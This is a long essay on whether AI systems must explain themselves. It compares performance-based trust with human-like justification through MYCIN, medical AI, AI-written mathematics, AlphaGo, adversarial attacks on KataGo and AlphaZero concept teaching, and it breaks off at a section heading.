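# Must an AI system explain itself? Superhuman performance and human-like justification

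## Two aims for AI, and the terms of the dispute

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to let people find out why a computer system produced its output. People ask for quite different explanations. A chess player reviewing a lost game asks why the program moved its rook to a square that looked pointless. A woman refused a loan asks why the lender's model scored her as a bad risk.

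The chess player can manage without an answer, and misses only a chance to learn if she doesn't get one. The rules of chess define winning, the program's results against strong opponents show how good its moves generally are, and anyone who doubts this move can test it by playing on from the position. The move is a verifiable output because people can check whether it is correct without knowing how the program produced it. Her program is a system valued for performance, one that people judge only by how well its outputs meet an agreed measure of success.

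The loan applicant cannot check her refusal that way, because a lender that turns her down never finds out whether she would have repaid. The lender may have excellent figures for its borrowers as a whole, but she cannot learn from them whether the model had her income right or used information that lenders should not use. A loan officer used to make this decision and had to defend it if an applicant complained. The model is a system that replaces judgement, meaning that it makes, or in effect settles, a decision about people that a person with authority used to make.

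### Outperforming people, or reasoning as they do

The two requests correspond roughly to two aims that AI researchers have pursued from the start. In *What Is AI?*, a section of their widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish four approaches to AI. Researchers differ in whether they measure a machine against human beings or against rationality, loosely "doing the right thing", and in whether they care about thought or behaviour.

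Acting humanly is the aim of the Turing test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its written replies from a person's. Thinking humanly also requires the computer's reasoning to resemble a person's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted more than correct solutions from their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems. Thinking rationally is the programme of formal logic, which goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Acting rationally means acting to get the best outcome, or the best expected outcome under uncertainty, by any internal process. A person who jerks their hand back from a hot stove acts rationally in this sense without reasoning.

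The fourth approach has prevailed for most of the field's history. Russell and Norvig give two reasons: it is more general than the logical approach, and its standard of success can be defined exactly in mathematics, while imitation of people can't. They compare it to flight, which engineers achieved once they stopped copying birds and started using wind tunnels. They add that early researchers often confused the aims, arguing that a program was a good model of human thought because it performed well. Modern authors treat these as separate claims.

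An approach that judges an AI system by its behaviour alone sets no condition on its inner workings, so nobody has to be able to follow them. The approach does need an objective, though, and not every task supplies one. According to the textbook, chess comes "with an objective built in", but driving does not, since a car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage. Lending looks more like driving. A lender can easily write down "predict who will repay", but that objective leaves out the law and fair treatment, so a model that meets it perfectly may still do things the lender would not want to defend.

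Reasoning as people do is also different from giving people reasons they can use, though writers often confuse the two. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, asked for something in between, machine reasoning on a scale that a human mind can follow. The question became a public dispute in June 2017, when Norvig, then Google's research director, questioned the value of explainable AI in a talk in Sydney, as Computerworld reported in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. He argued that people are also poor at explaining themselves, because they decide first and, when asked, generate an explanation that may not be the true one. The statistician Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, found this point about people reasonable. David Ferrucci, who had run IBM's Watson project for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, disagreed with Norvig's position in Axios' *The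 battle behind making machines more human-like*. He wanted a rationale he could criticise, and did not want to gamble on a computer's conclusion without one.

Norvig and Ferrucci were partly arguing about different things. Norvig doubted that stated reasons report the process behind a decision. Ferrucci wanted an argument he could attack, and an argument can be good or bad whatever process produced it. An explanation is an account of what led a system to an output, while a justification is an account of why an output or decision is right or permissible by some standard. The chess player may be content with a justification, such as a line of play in which the odd rook move wins a pawn, even if the program never singled that line out. The loan applicant has use for both an explanation and a justification.

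### Why access to every weight is not enough

It is hard to get explanations from neural networks, the models behind most recent AI. A neural network is a long arithmetical formula. The lender's version would take in a list of numbers for each applicant (income, existing debt, months in the current job) and use layers of simple units to calculate one number, the estimated chance of default. In a common design, each unit multiplies every number it receives (x) by a weight (w), adds up the products and a constant (b), and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative: max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The next layer does the same with the results.

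An algorithm, not a person, chooses the weights. Engineers start them at random values, run the formula on past loans with known outcomes, and measure the error. The algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula predicts well on those loans and, if the training has worked, on new ones.

The engineers can print every weight and replay every multiplication for a single applicant, but this complete record doesn't answer her question. One reason is that training adjusts the weights only to reduce the final error, so nothing pushes a unit to represent an idea that a loan officer would recognise. An idea like "unstable employment" may be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also contributes to other patterns.

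The other reason is that the units make the effect of one input depend on the others. Take a unit that computes max(0, income − debt), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. For an applicant with an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.4, the unit outputs 0, and it would still output 0 if her income rose to 0.35. For an applicant with the same debt and an income of 0.6, it outputs 0.2, and the same small rise in income increases the output to 0.25. A person can keep one such unit in mind, perhaps ten, but networks have from thousands to many billions of weights, and each layer works on the mixtures that the previous layer made. A strong chess program typically also searches through millions of continuations, using a network to score positions, so the full record behind the rook move is even longer.

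This is only one way a system can be hard to see into. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a study of spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, distinguishes three. A company or a state may keep the system secret on purpose, the people who face it may lack the technical training to read it, or the difficulty may come from the character of machine learning and the scale at which it works. A court could deal with secrecy by ordering the lender to publish its model, and the applicant could make up for her lack of training by hiring a statistician, but the statistician would still have to interpret the printout. The difficulty that remains is opacity in the narrow sense that matters most here, where people cannot follow why a system produced a given output even with full access to its calculations.

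Making algorithms transparent would not end every complaint about them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the Pentagon research agency DARPA, cites four complaints listed by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Two of them, confidentiality and complexity, are obstacles to understanding. The other two, unreasonableness and injustice, can remain even when an algorithm is fully understood. A person may see exactly how an algorithm works and still want a justification of it under a legal or moral code, which access to the weights cannot provide.

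### MYCIN and the written rule

Opacity of this kind was not always normal in AI. In the 1970s the most prominent AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules supplied by specialists, and some of them could explain their conclusions on request. The best known is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. A typical rule ran: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The number, called a certainty factor, measured how strongly the experts believed the conclusion when the conditions held.

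The explanations began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use as code in the programming language LISP. The group saw that the same rule in English would tell a physician, at least in part, why the program was asking its question. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

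Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a sample consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists the findings so far, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Then it prints Rule 37: if the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 again) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the physician types WHY again, the program goes up a level to Rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. He can also type HOW to go down a level. When he asks how the program established the finding about oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When he asks about the gram stain, it prints "You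 said so" and the number of the question he had answered.

MYCIN did all this with simple machinery. It worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of the organism, to the rules that could establish it, then treated those rules' conditions as further goals. It recorded each goal, each rule it tried, and whether the rule succeeded in a tree. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. Because the rules were all built from 60 standard parts, templates could turn any rule into English. The resulting text was an explanation in the strict sense, and an accurate one, because it came from the same rules and record that had produced the advice.

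MYCIN gave reasons in human terms, but Scott and colleagues did not claim that it reasoned as physicians do. They wrote that such a system need not imitate human reasoning, provided it uses the same or similar knowledge to reach the same or similar answers.

MYCIN could not justify its rules. Clancey discovered this when he tried to use them to teach medical students, as he reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain that reason and could only print the rule. The order of its questions sometimes had even less behind it. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because somebody had typed in one rule first. A loan applicant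 would meet the same limit if a rule-based lender told her that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. She would know what had led to the refusal, but not whether the 40 per cent threshold was sensible or lawful.

Clancey's observations of physicians also help Norvig's side. Physicians who believed and followed such rules very often could not explain why the rules were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. He thought this was normal for experts, who drop intermediate steps that stay the same from case to case. For tetracycline, at least, the missing steps existed, and a student could look them up.

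In a survey of 200 physicians, explanation ranked as the most important requirement for a computer consultant, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of fifteen desirable abilities in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. These stated preferences don't show that explanations would have brought MYCIN into the clinic. The obstacles the review lists for MYCIN in the late 1970s are mostly mundane: staff had to enter the data by hand, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took twenty minutes.

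Learned models removed the conditions that had made explanation easy. MYCIN's rules began as statements in a physician's vocabulary, and templates could turn them back into statements. A sceptic could also ask the doctors whose knowledge the rules represented about a doubtful rule. Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but more than a decade later he thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The weights in a lender's network never were statements, and no person wrote them who could be asked to justify them.

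Research on explanation declined along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. By their account, research then revived as users found that they could not defend the decisions of learned systems and developers found that they often did not understand the systems they had built. Mueller and colleagues warned in 2019 that researchers might struggle to get from deep networks even the kind of explanation that critics had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

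Some learned models avoid the problem because they are interpretable, meaning simple enough that a person can trace how they turn inputs into an output. The review's example is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a single weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights are the same for every applicant, so a lender whose model uses only a few inputs can tell a rejected applicant exactly how much her debt counted against her. Executives can also follow such a model and defend it to shareholders and regulators. According to the review, they can no longer do this with deep networks.

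## The argument that performance is enough

A lender that replaces logistic regression with a deep network can no longer tell a rejected applicant how much her debt counted against her. It may reply that she loses little, because the network predicts defaults better and so gets more applicants right. Behind this reply is a general argument with four premises:

1. People agree on what counts as success.
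2. They can check the system's outputs against that measure without knowing how the system produced them.
3. The cases in their tests resemble the cases they will use the system on.
4. The measure leaves out nothing that matters.

If all four conditions hold, nobody needs an explanation of any particular output. A chess program comes close to satisfying them. Most of the systems people argue about satisfy only some.

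### Which outputs people can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, sorts AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them. A third party can verify some outputs, as when a biopsy shows whether a program was right to classify a mole as cancerous. Other outputs, such as chess moves, can be judged by whether they lead to a win, as an odd-looking move by the Go program AlphaGo did.

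Nobody can verify what Robbins calls "ideals", outputs that pick out the best of something. A hiring program may choose a candidate who turns out to be an excellent employee, but a rejected candidate might have been better. He also considers generative AI's output unverifiable. People can check the factual claims in a generated text, but they judge the text itself by whether it serves their purpose.

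Robbins thinks a doctor gains no control over a diagnosis by learning that the program reacted to a certain pattern at the mole's edge, because the biopsy determines whether the mole is cancerous. Researchers might still want to know, since an unexpected feature could suggest a new hypothesis about skin cancer.

A biopsy can show whether a program judged a mole correctly, but doctors take biopsies of the moles that the program flags. A cancer that it labels harmless may never get a biopsy, so the worst kind of mistake can go unnoticed, much as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A hospital that wants to know its program's true error rate has to check some of the moles it labels harmless too.

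The argument's first premise is already a problem when it is applied to ideals. Hiring committees disagree about what makes a good candidate, for example about whether an academic's citation record predicts future work. An employer can avoid this disagreement by having the program predict something measurable, such as whether a new employee will still be there in a year. The employer can then check the prediction, but whether someone stays is a different question from whether they were a good candidate.

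Where people need to understand a decision, Robbins would avoid opaque models altogether rather than rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, score each input by how much it contributed to the output. He compares people who use such explanations to people who hear a translation from German but know no German, and so can't judge its quality. In hiring, he argues, people need to examine the criteria themselves, and a post hoc tool is like an outside committee that guesses at the real committee's reasons without speaking to it.

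### Trusting a track record

People often lack the means or the time to check each output. In those cases, defenders of performance point to the system's record. They can draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Someone who recognises her neighbour across the street is justified in believing it is him, though she has no idea how her brain recognises faces.

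Durán and Jongsma applied a version of this view, computational reliabilism, to medical AI in 2021. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) summarises what it requires beyond a high score. Developers must validate the system on samples from outside its training data, compare its results with those of rival and earlier systems, and consult experts at every stage of the design. A doctor may then rely on the system's diagnoses without an explanation of each one.

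Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could give the doctor better grounds. Suppose a second program draws a heatmap of the parts of a scan that most affected the diagnosis. The doctor has an appealing picture, but no reason to believe it shows what the first program did. To provide one, somebody would have to make the second program transparent as well, and then whatever tool they used to do that.

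Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, considers this regress less serious than it looks, because many explanation tools are not black boxes. The remaining concern is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Some tools are faithful because they provide only limited information. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, correctly identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Buijsman grants that such tools do not make the system transparent, but he does not think this proves that nothing could.

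Buijsman makes a more damaging point about single cases. A system can be right often enough to deserve trust in general and still do badly with unusual patients, and a doctor has one particular patient in front of her. Software can flag that this patient is unlike those in the training data, but that doesn't show her whether the system handled the difference sensibly or went badly wrong. Insight into the system's processing might, if she knows enough medicine to judge it, though he leaves open whether people catch more mistakes this way.

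Medicine also supplies the best-known precedent for relying on results. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London pointed out, in passages that Buijsman quotes, that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because theory predicted fewer recurrences, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is patchy, and that reversing this priority harms patients.

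Buijsman objects that a treatment differs from a decision. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say that she prescribed it because the patient had certain symptoms and the drug had helped similar patients in trials. A diagnostic program takes over the part of her work that she had reasons for.

This weakens the analogy but leaves much of London's argument intact. The doctor's reason for choosing lithium is the drug's record of results, and Buijsman allows that people may value a doctor's reliability more than her ability to give reasons. But the precedent is limited, because a trial justifies a prescription only for patients like those in the trial and only for the outcome the researchers measured.

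### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a hospital tests a program for reading eye scans on 1,000 independent cases and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. A program that fails with probability p on each case has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing all 1,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. A program with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all, so the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent.

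The bound covers only the kind of case that the hospital tested. Suppose that 5 per cent of real patients have scans of a kind missing from the test, and that the program fails on 40 per cent of those. The overall failure rate can then reach

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 40% = 0.285% + 2% ≈ 2.3%,

more than seven times the figure that the test seemed to guarantee. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. After 10,000 clean results the bound for the familiar cases drops to 0.03 per cent, but the overall rate can still be just over 2 per cent. A random sample of the hospital's actual patients would have exposed the problem quickly, because 1,000 of them would include about 50 of the missing kind and the program would fail on about 20. The hospital has to know which patients it will see in order to draw that sample.

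Google had this problem with a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. Theunissen and Browning recount that the company trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred images and that it was about 90 per cent accurate, roughly the human level. In practice, many photographs were blurred, dark or off centre. The system did far worse on these or could not read them at all, and it became a burden on the nurses who had to use it.

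The accuracy figure came from good photographs, so nobody could have predicted the problem from it, but people who knew how clinics photograph eyes could have warned of it. Somebody who understands the task has to decide which cases belong in the test, which mistakes count as serious and when the system needs testing again. Theunissen and Browning therefore argue that doctors need an "institutional explanation", an account of what the developers were trying to achieve, how they tested the system, where it works and who will keep checking it. Their example is a melanoma detector trained mainly on light-skinned people. A doctor who knows this has a good reason to distrust it on darker skin, even though she doesn't know how it reached any particular result.

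Explaining why a system's tests deserve trust is much easier than explaining what happened inside the network. A defender of performance can accept that somebody must provide this institutional explanation and still make the narrower claim that nobody needs an explanation of each output.

### What the measure leaves out

Even a perfectly representative test measures only what its designers chose to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give this as the main reason for wanting explanations. They accept that many systems need none, either because a bad result has no significant consequences or because people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They argue that other systems need explanations because people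 have formulated the problem incompletely.

They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for it. They can't do the same for an aim that nobody wrote down. A clinical system might choose the treatments that lower cholesterol most effectively and ignore whether patients will keep taking them. Fairness, which the lender's objective left out, may be too abstract to write into it completely. The aim of research is knowledge, which nobody has completely specified either.

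A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows how an accurate system can mislead. According to Theunissen and Browning, it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the population as a whole. This struck doctors as wrong, since pneumonia is especially dangerous for asthmatics. The reason was that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The low score was correct as a prediction of deaths under normal practice, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have caused deaths by denying asthmatics that care.

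Writers on both sides cite this case. London took it to show that people should use a system only for the exact task on which they have validated it. That is sound advice, but the hospital can follow it only if somebody notices that predicting deaths and allocating beds are different tasks. An explanation that lists asthma as a reason for a low score would make the difference hard to miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to reveal such gaps. There are other ways. For discrimination, for instance, the philosopher Krishnan prefers to examine outcomes and training data.

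### Proofs that few people can follow

Mathematics ought to be the best case for the performance argument. Mathematicians agree that a proof must be valid, and its validity does not depend on who or what wrote it. They can also translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to ask whether a sample of test cases was representative.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the collection has 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700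 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could have flaws.

Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought seven were relevant and found only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about those without a Lean check.

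A Lean check guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, which may not be the statement mathematicians care about. For example, one conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless translator wrote "some" instead of "every", Lean would accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a complete proof. On 10 October 2026, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems. Here too, people who understand the task have to confirm that the test measures the right thing.

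The difficulty varies. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part ½. The model's 199-page paper claims that none has a real part above ⅞, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. They also report that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check.

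This result is about as certain as a new theorem can be. It is also useful, because mathematicians can now drop an assumption from many other theorems, and Leech and colleagues already point to a follow-up paper. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had achieved it would receive an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

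Readers have learned very little from other papers so far. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean certificate would not have helped him, because it can establish that every step is valid without showing which idea made the proof work or where else to try it. Some mathematicians doubt that the field can build on such results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. They may be too pessimistic, since people can study a correct proof for years and extract its ideas, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops where they can try. But those people would have to work out the explanation themselves, after the machine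 had met the agreed measure of success.

A result can also be correct without properly crediting earlier work. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier batch from August 2026, OpenAI supplied a Lean certificate for every result. Experts who read the accompanying paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly.

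Sometimes outsiders cannot check even whether an AI system's output is correct, because they don't have access to it. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

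In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean formalisation. The same article reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem holds is therefore studying an argument that the computer did not check.

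## Game-playing and protein structure prediction

In mathematics, someone has to confirm that the statement checked was the right one. Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules determine who won. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capturing any enemy group they completely surround. Protein structure prediction has a similarly clear test, since experimenters can measure where a protein's atoms are. If performance without an explanation is enough anywhere outside formal proof, it should be enough for these two tasks.

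### How AlphaGo chose move 37

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search.

The policy network estimates how likely an expert would be to choose each legal move. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's actual move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself, and the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. The team used another 30 million positions from the copy's games against itself, each with a known winner, to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

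AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search. It runs many simulated continuations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, then updates Q for every move on the path. After the search, it plays the move it has tried most often.

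In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. That figure is an estimate of how likely a human player would be to choose the move, because AlphaGo's search took its initial move probabilities from a network trained on human moves. This network worked better in the search than a stronger copy of it, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

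Suppose a conventional move has P = 0.3 and an odd one has P = 0.0001. Under the formula, the conventional move's bonus starts out 3,000 times as large, and the search has to try that move about 3,000 times before the two bonuses are equal. The odd move can become the most visited only if the simulations that go through it turn out very well. Move 37 must therefore have had a very high Q, as the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out.

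This explains why AlphaGo played the move, and the explanation is faithful because the program used exactly these numbers. But a Go player would learn little from it, because "the simulations went well" doesn't explain what the stone accomplishes on the board. Players had to work that out for themselves. Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but the move persuaded him that it was creative.

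Move 37 showed that a program can find strong moves to which its own model of human play assigns almost no probability. But AlphaGo's play still had gaps. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was just as improbable, and it helped him to his only win of the match.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

One win by a player of Lee's strength proves little about hidden weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could feed positions to KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

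The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It left stray stones inside KataGo's territory and led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, territory with enemy stones in it did not count, so KataGo lost. A Go player could fairly call this a technicality, but the researchers thought it worth blocking and barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome.

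The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this one won by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo responds too late. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, when KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. At 10 million visits it still won 72 per cent. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

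The adversary loses at Go even to amateurs, but human experts can copy its trick without a computer's help and have used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats any human, but a human amateur beats the adversary. Beating a player therefore does not imply being better than everyone that player beats. Nor does it prove competence. KataGo's victories over strong players did not show that it could judge whether a ring of its own stones was safe, which amateurs learn easily, and the adversary's victories over KataGo, the strongest public program in the world, did not show that it could play Go. A record of wins supports conclusions only about opponents who play roughly as the past opponents did.

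KataGo's developer and outside researchers both tried to repair the fault. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The developer had started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from hand-made positions that showed the attack. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers retrained the adversary against the defended network, it won 92 per cent of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

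For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to beat it. The third defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. The new program reached professional strength but lost to the same kind of attack. The table gives results for the first two defences. Sixty-four visits are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

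| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | KataGo gives away two stones for nothing | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| More hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by an attacker that had met none of the earlier rounds | 512 | 81% |
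| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences partly worked. After each round, KataGo won more than 95 per cent of games against the attack it had just practised on, and new attacks became harder to train when KataGo searched more deeply. But what it learned from one ring did not reliably carry over to a ring of a slightly different shape, although people find all of these variants about equally easy to defend against. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play, in which a program practises against an opponent with the same blind spots.

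An automated search for games KataGo would lose found this weakness without any explanation of the program's moves, and would probably have been the better tool even if KataGo had come with a commentary. Explanation could be more useful for repair. The developers trained KataGo on examples of the failure, which fixed those examples. An account of how the network decides that a group of stones is safe could show whether a repair had removed the fault or only moved it elsewhere. Such an account might lead to a sturdier program, but this remains a hope, since none of the three defences worked that way.

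### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A Go or chess player who wants to improve needs more than a program's results. Any modern engine can give her the best move, but only for one position at a time. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is interesting to learn from because it learned chess entirely from games against itself. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could detect many human chess concepts in its network.

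Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people did not have yet. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that its units output for a given position. To find one, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with continuations that its search had rejected. They looked for a list of numbers v that satisfied

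v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those in a rejected one. A direction that meets this condition picks out something at least as strongly present in the line that AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.) Among all the solutions they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and leaves a concept that involves few units.

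Most such directions would be useless for teaching, so the researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. It had to contain information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human grandmasters, and a second network without the concept had to improve at the relevant positions after training on examples of it.

A direction in the network's activations can fit the data without affecting which moves the network chooses. The researchers checked for this using known strategic themes, with 100 chess problems for each. When they pushed the activations along a theme's direction, the network solved more of that theme's problems, which suggests that the directions influence its moves.

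The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then took part in a study. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four players did better the second time, with scores rising from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. These percentages come from very few puzzles. Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

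That is encouraging, but the last set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues list varying difficulty among the possible influences. There was also no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may reflect general familiarity with its style. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues say only that the results "suggest an improvement".

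The players' comments are better evidence that they had learned something specific. In one position, most strong players would capture with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is slow but keeps the advantage. In another, it moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that will matter several moves later. The grandmaster who missed that idea called it clever and explained why it worked. That player had found the right move in none of four earlier puzzles on the same concept, but then found it in two of four new ones.

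Teaching also failed sometimes. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, then missed the corresponding move in the final test. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it. The researchers suspect that these players rejected it because of established principles, such as bringing the king to safety early.

AlphaZero never explained itself in words. The researchers used its internal workings to choose a good set of examples, and the grandmasters supplied the reasons. This kind of teaching needs some access to how the system works, or at least a way to tell which positions belong together. It also depends heavily on the pupil, since a beginner who saw the same lines would probably not understand why the queen moved back.

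### From a sequence to coordinates

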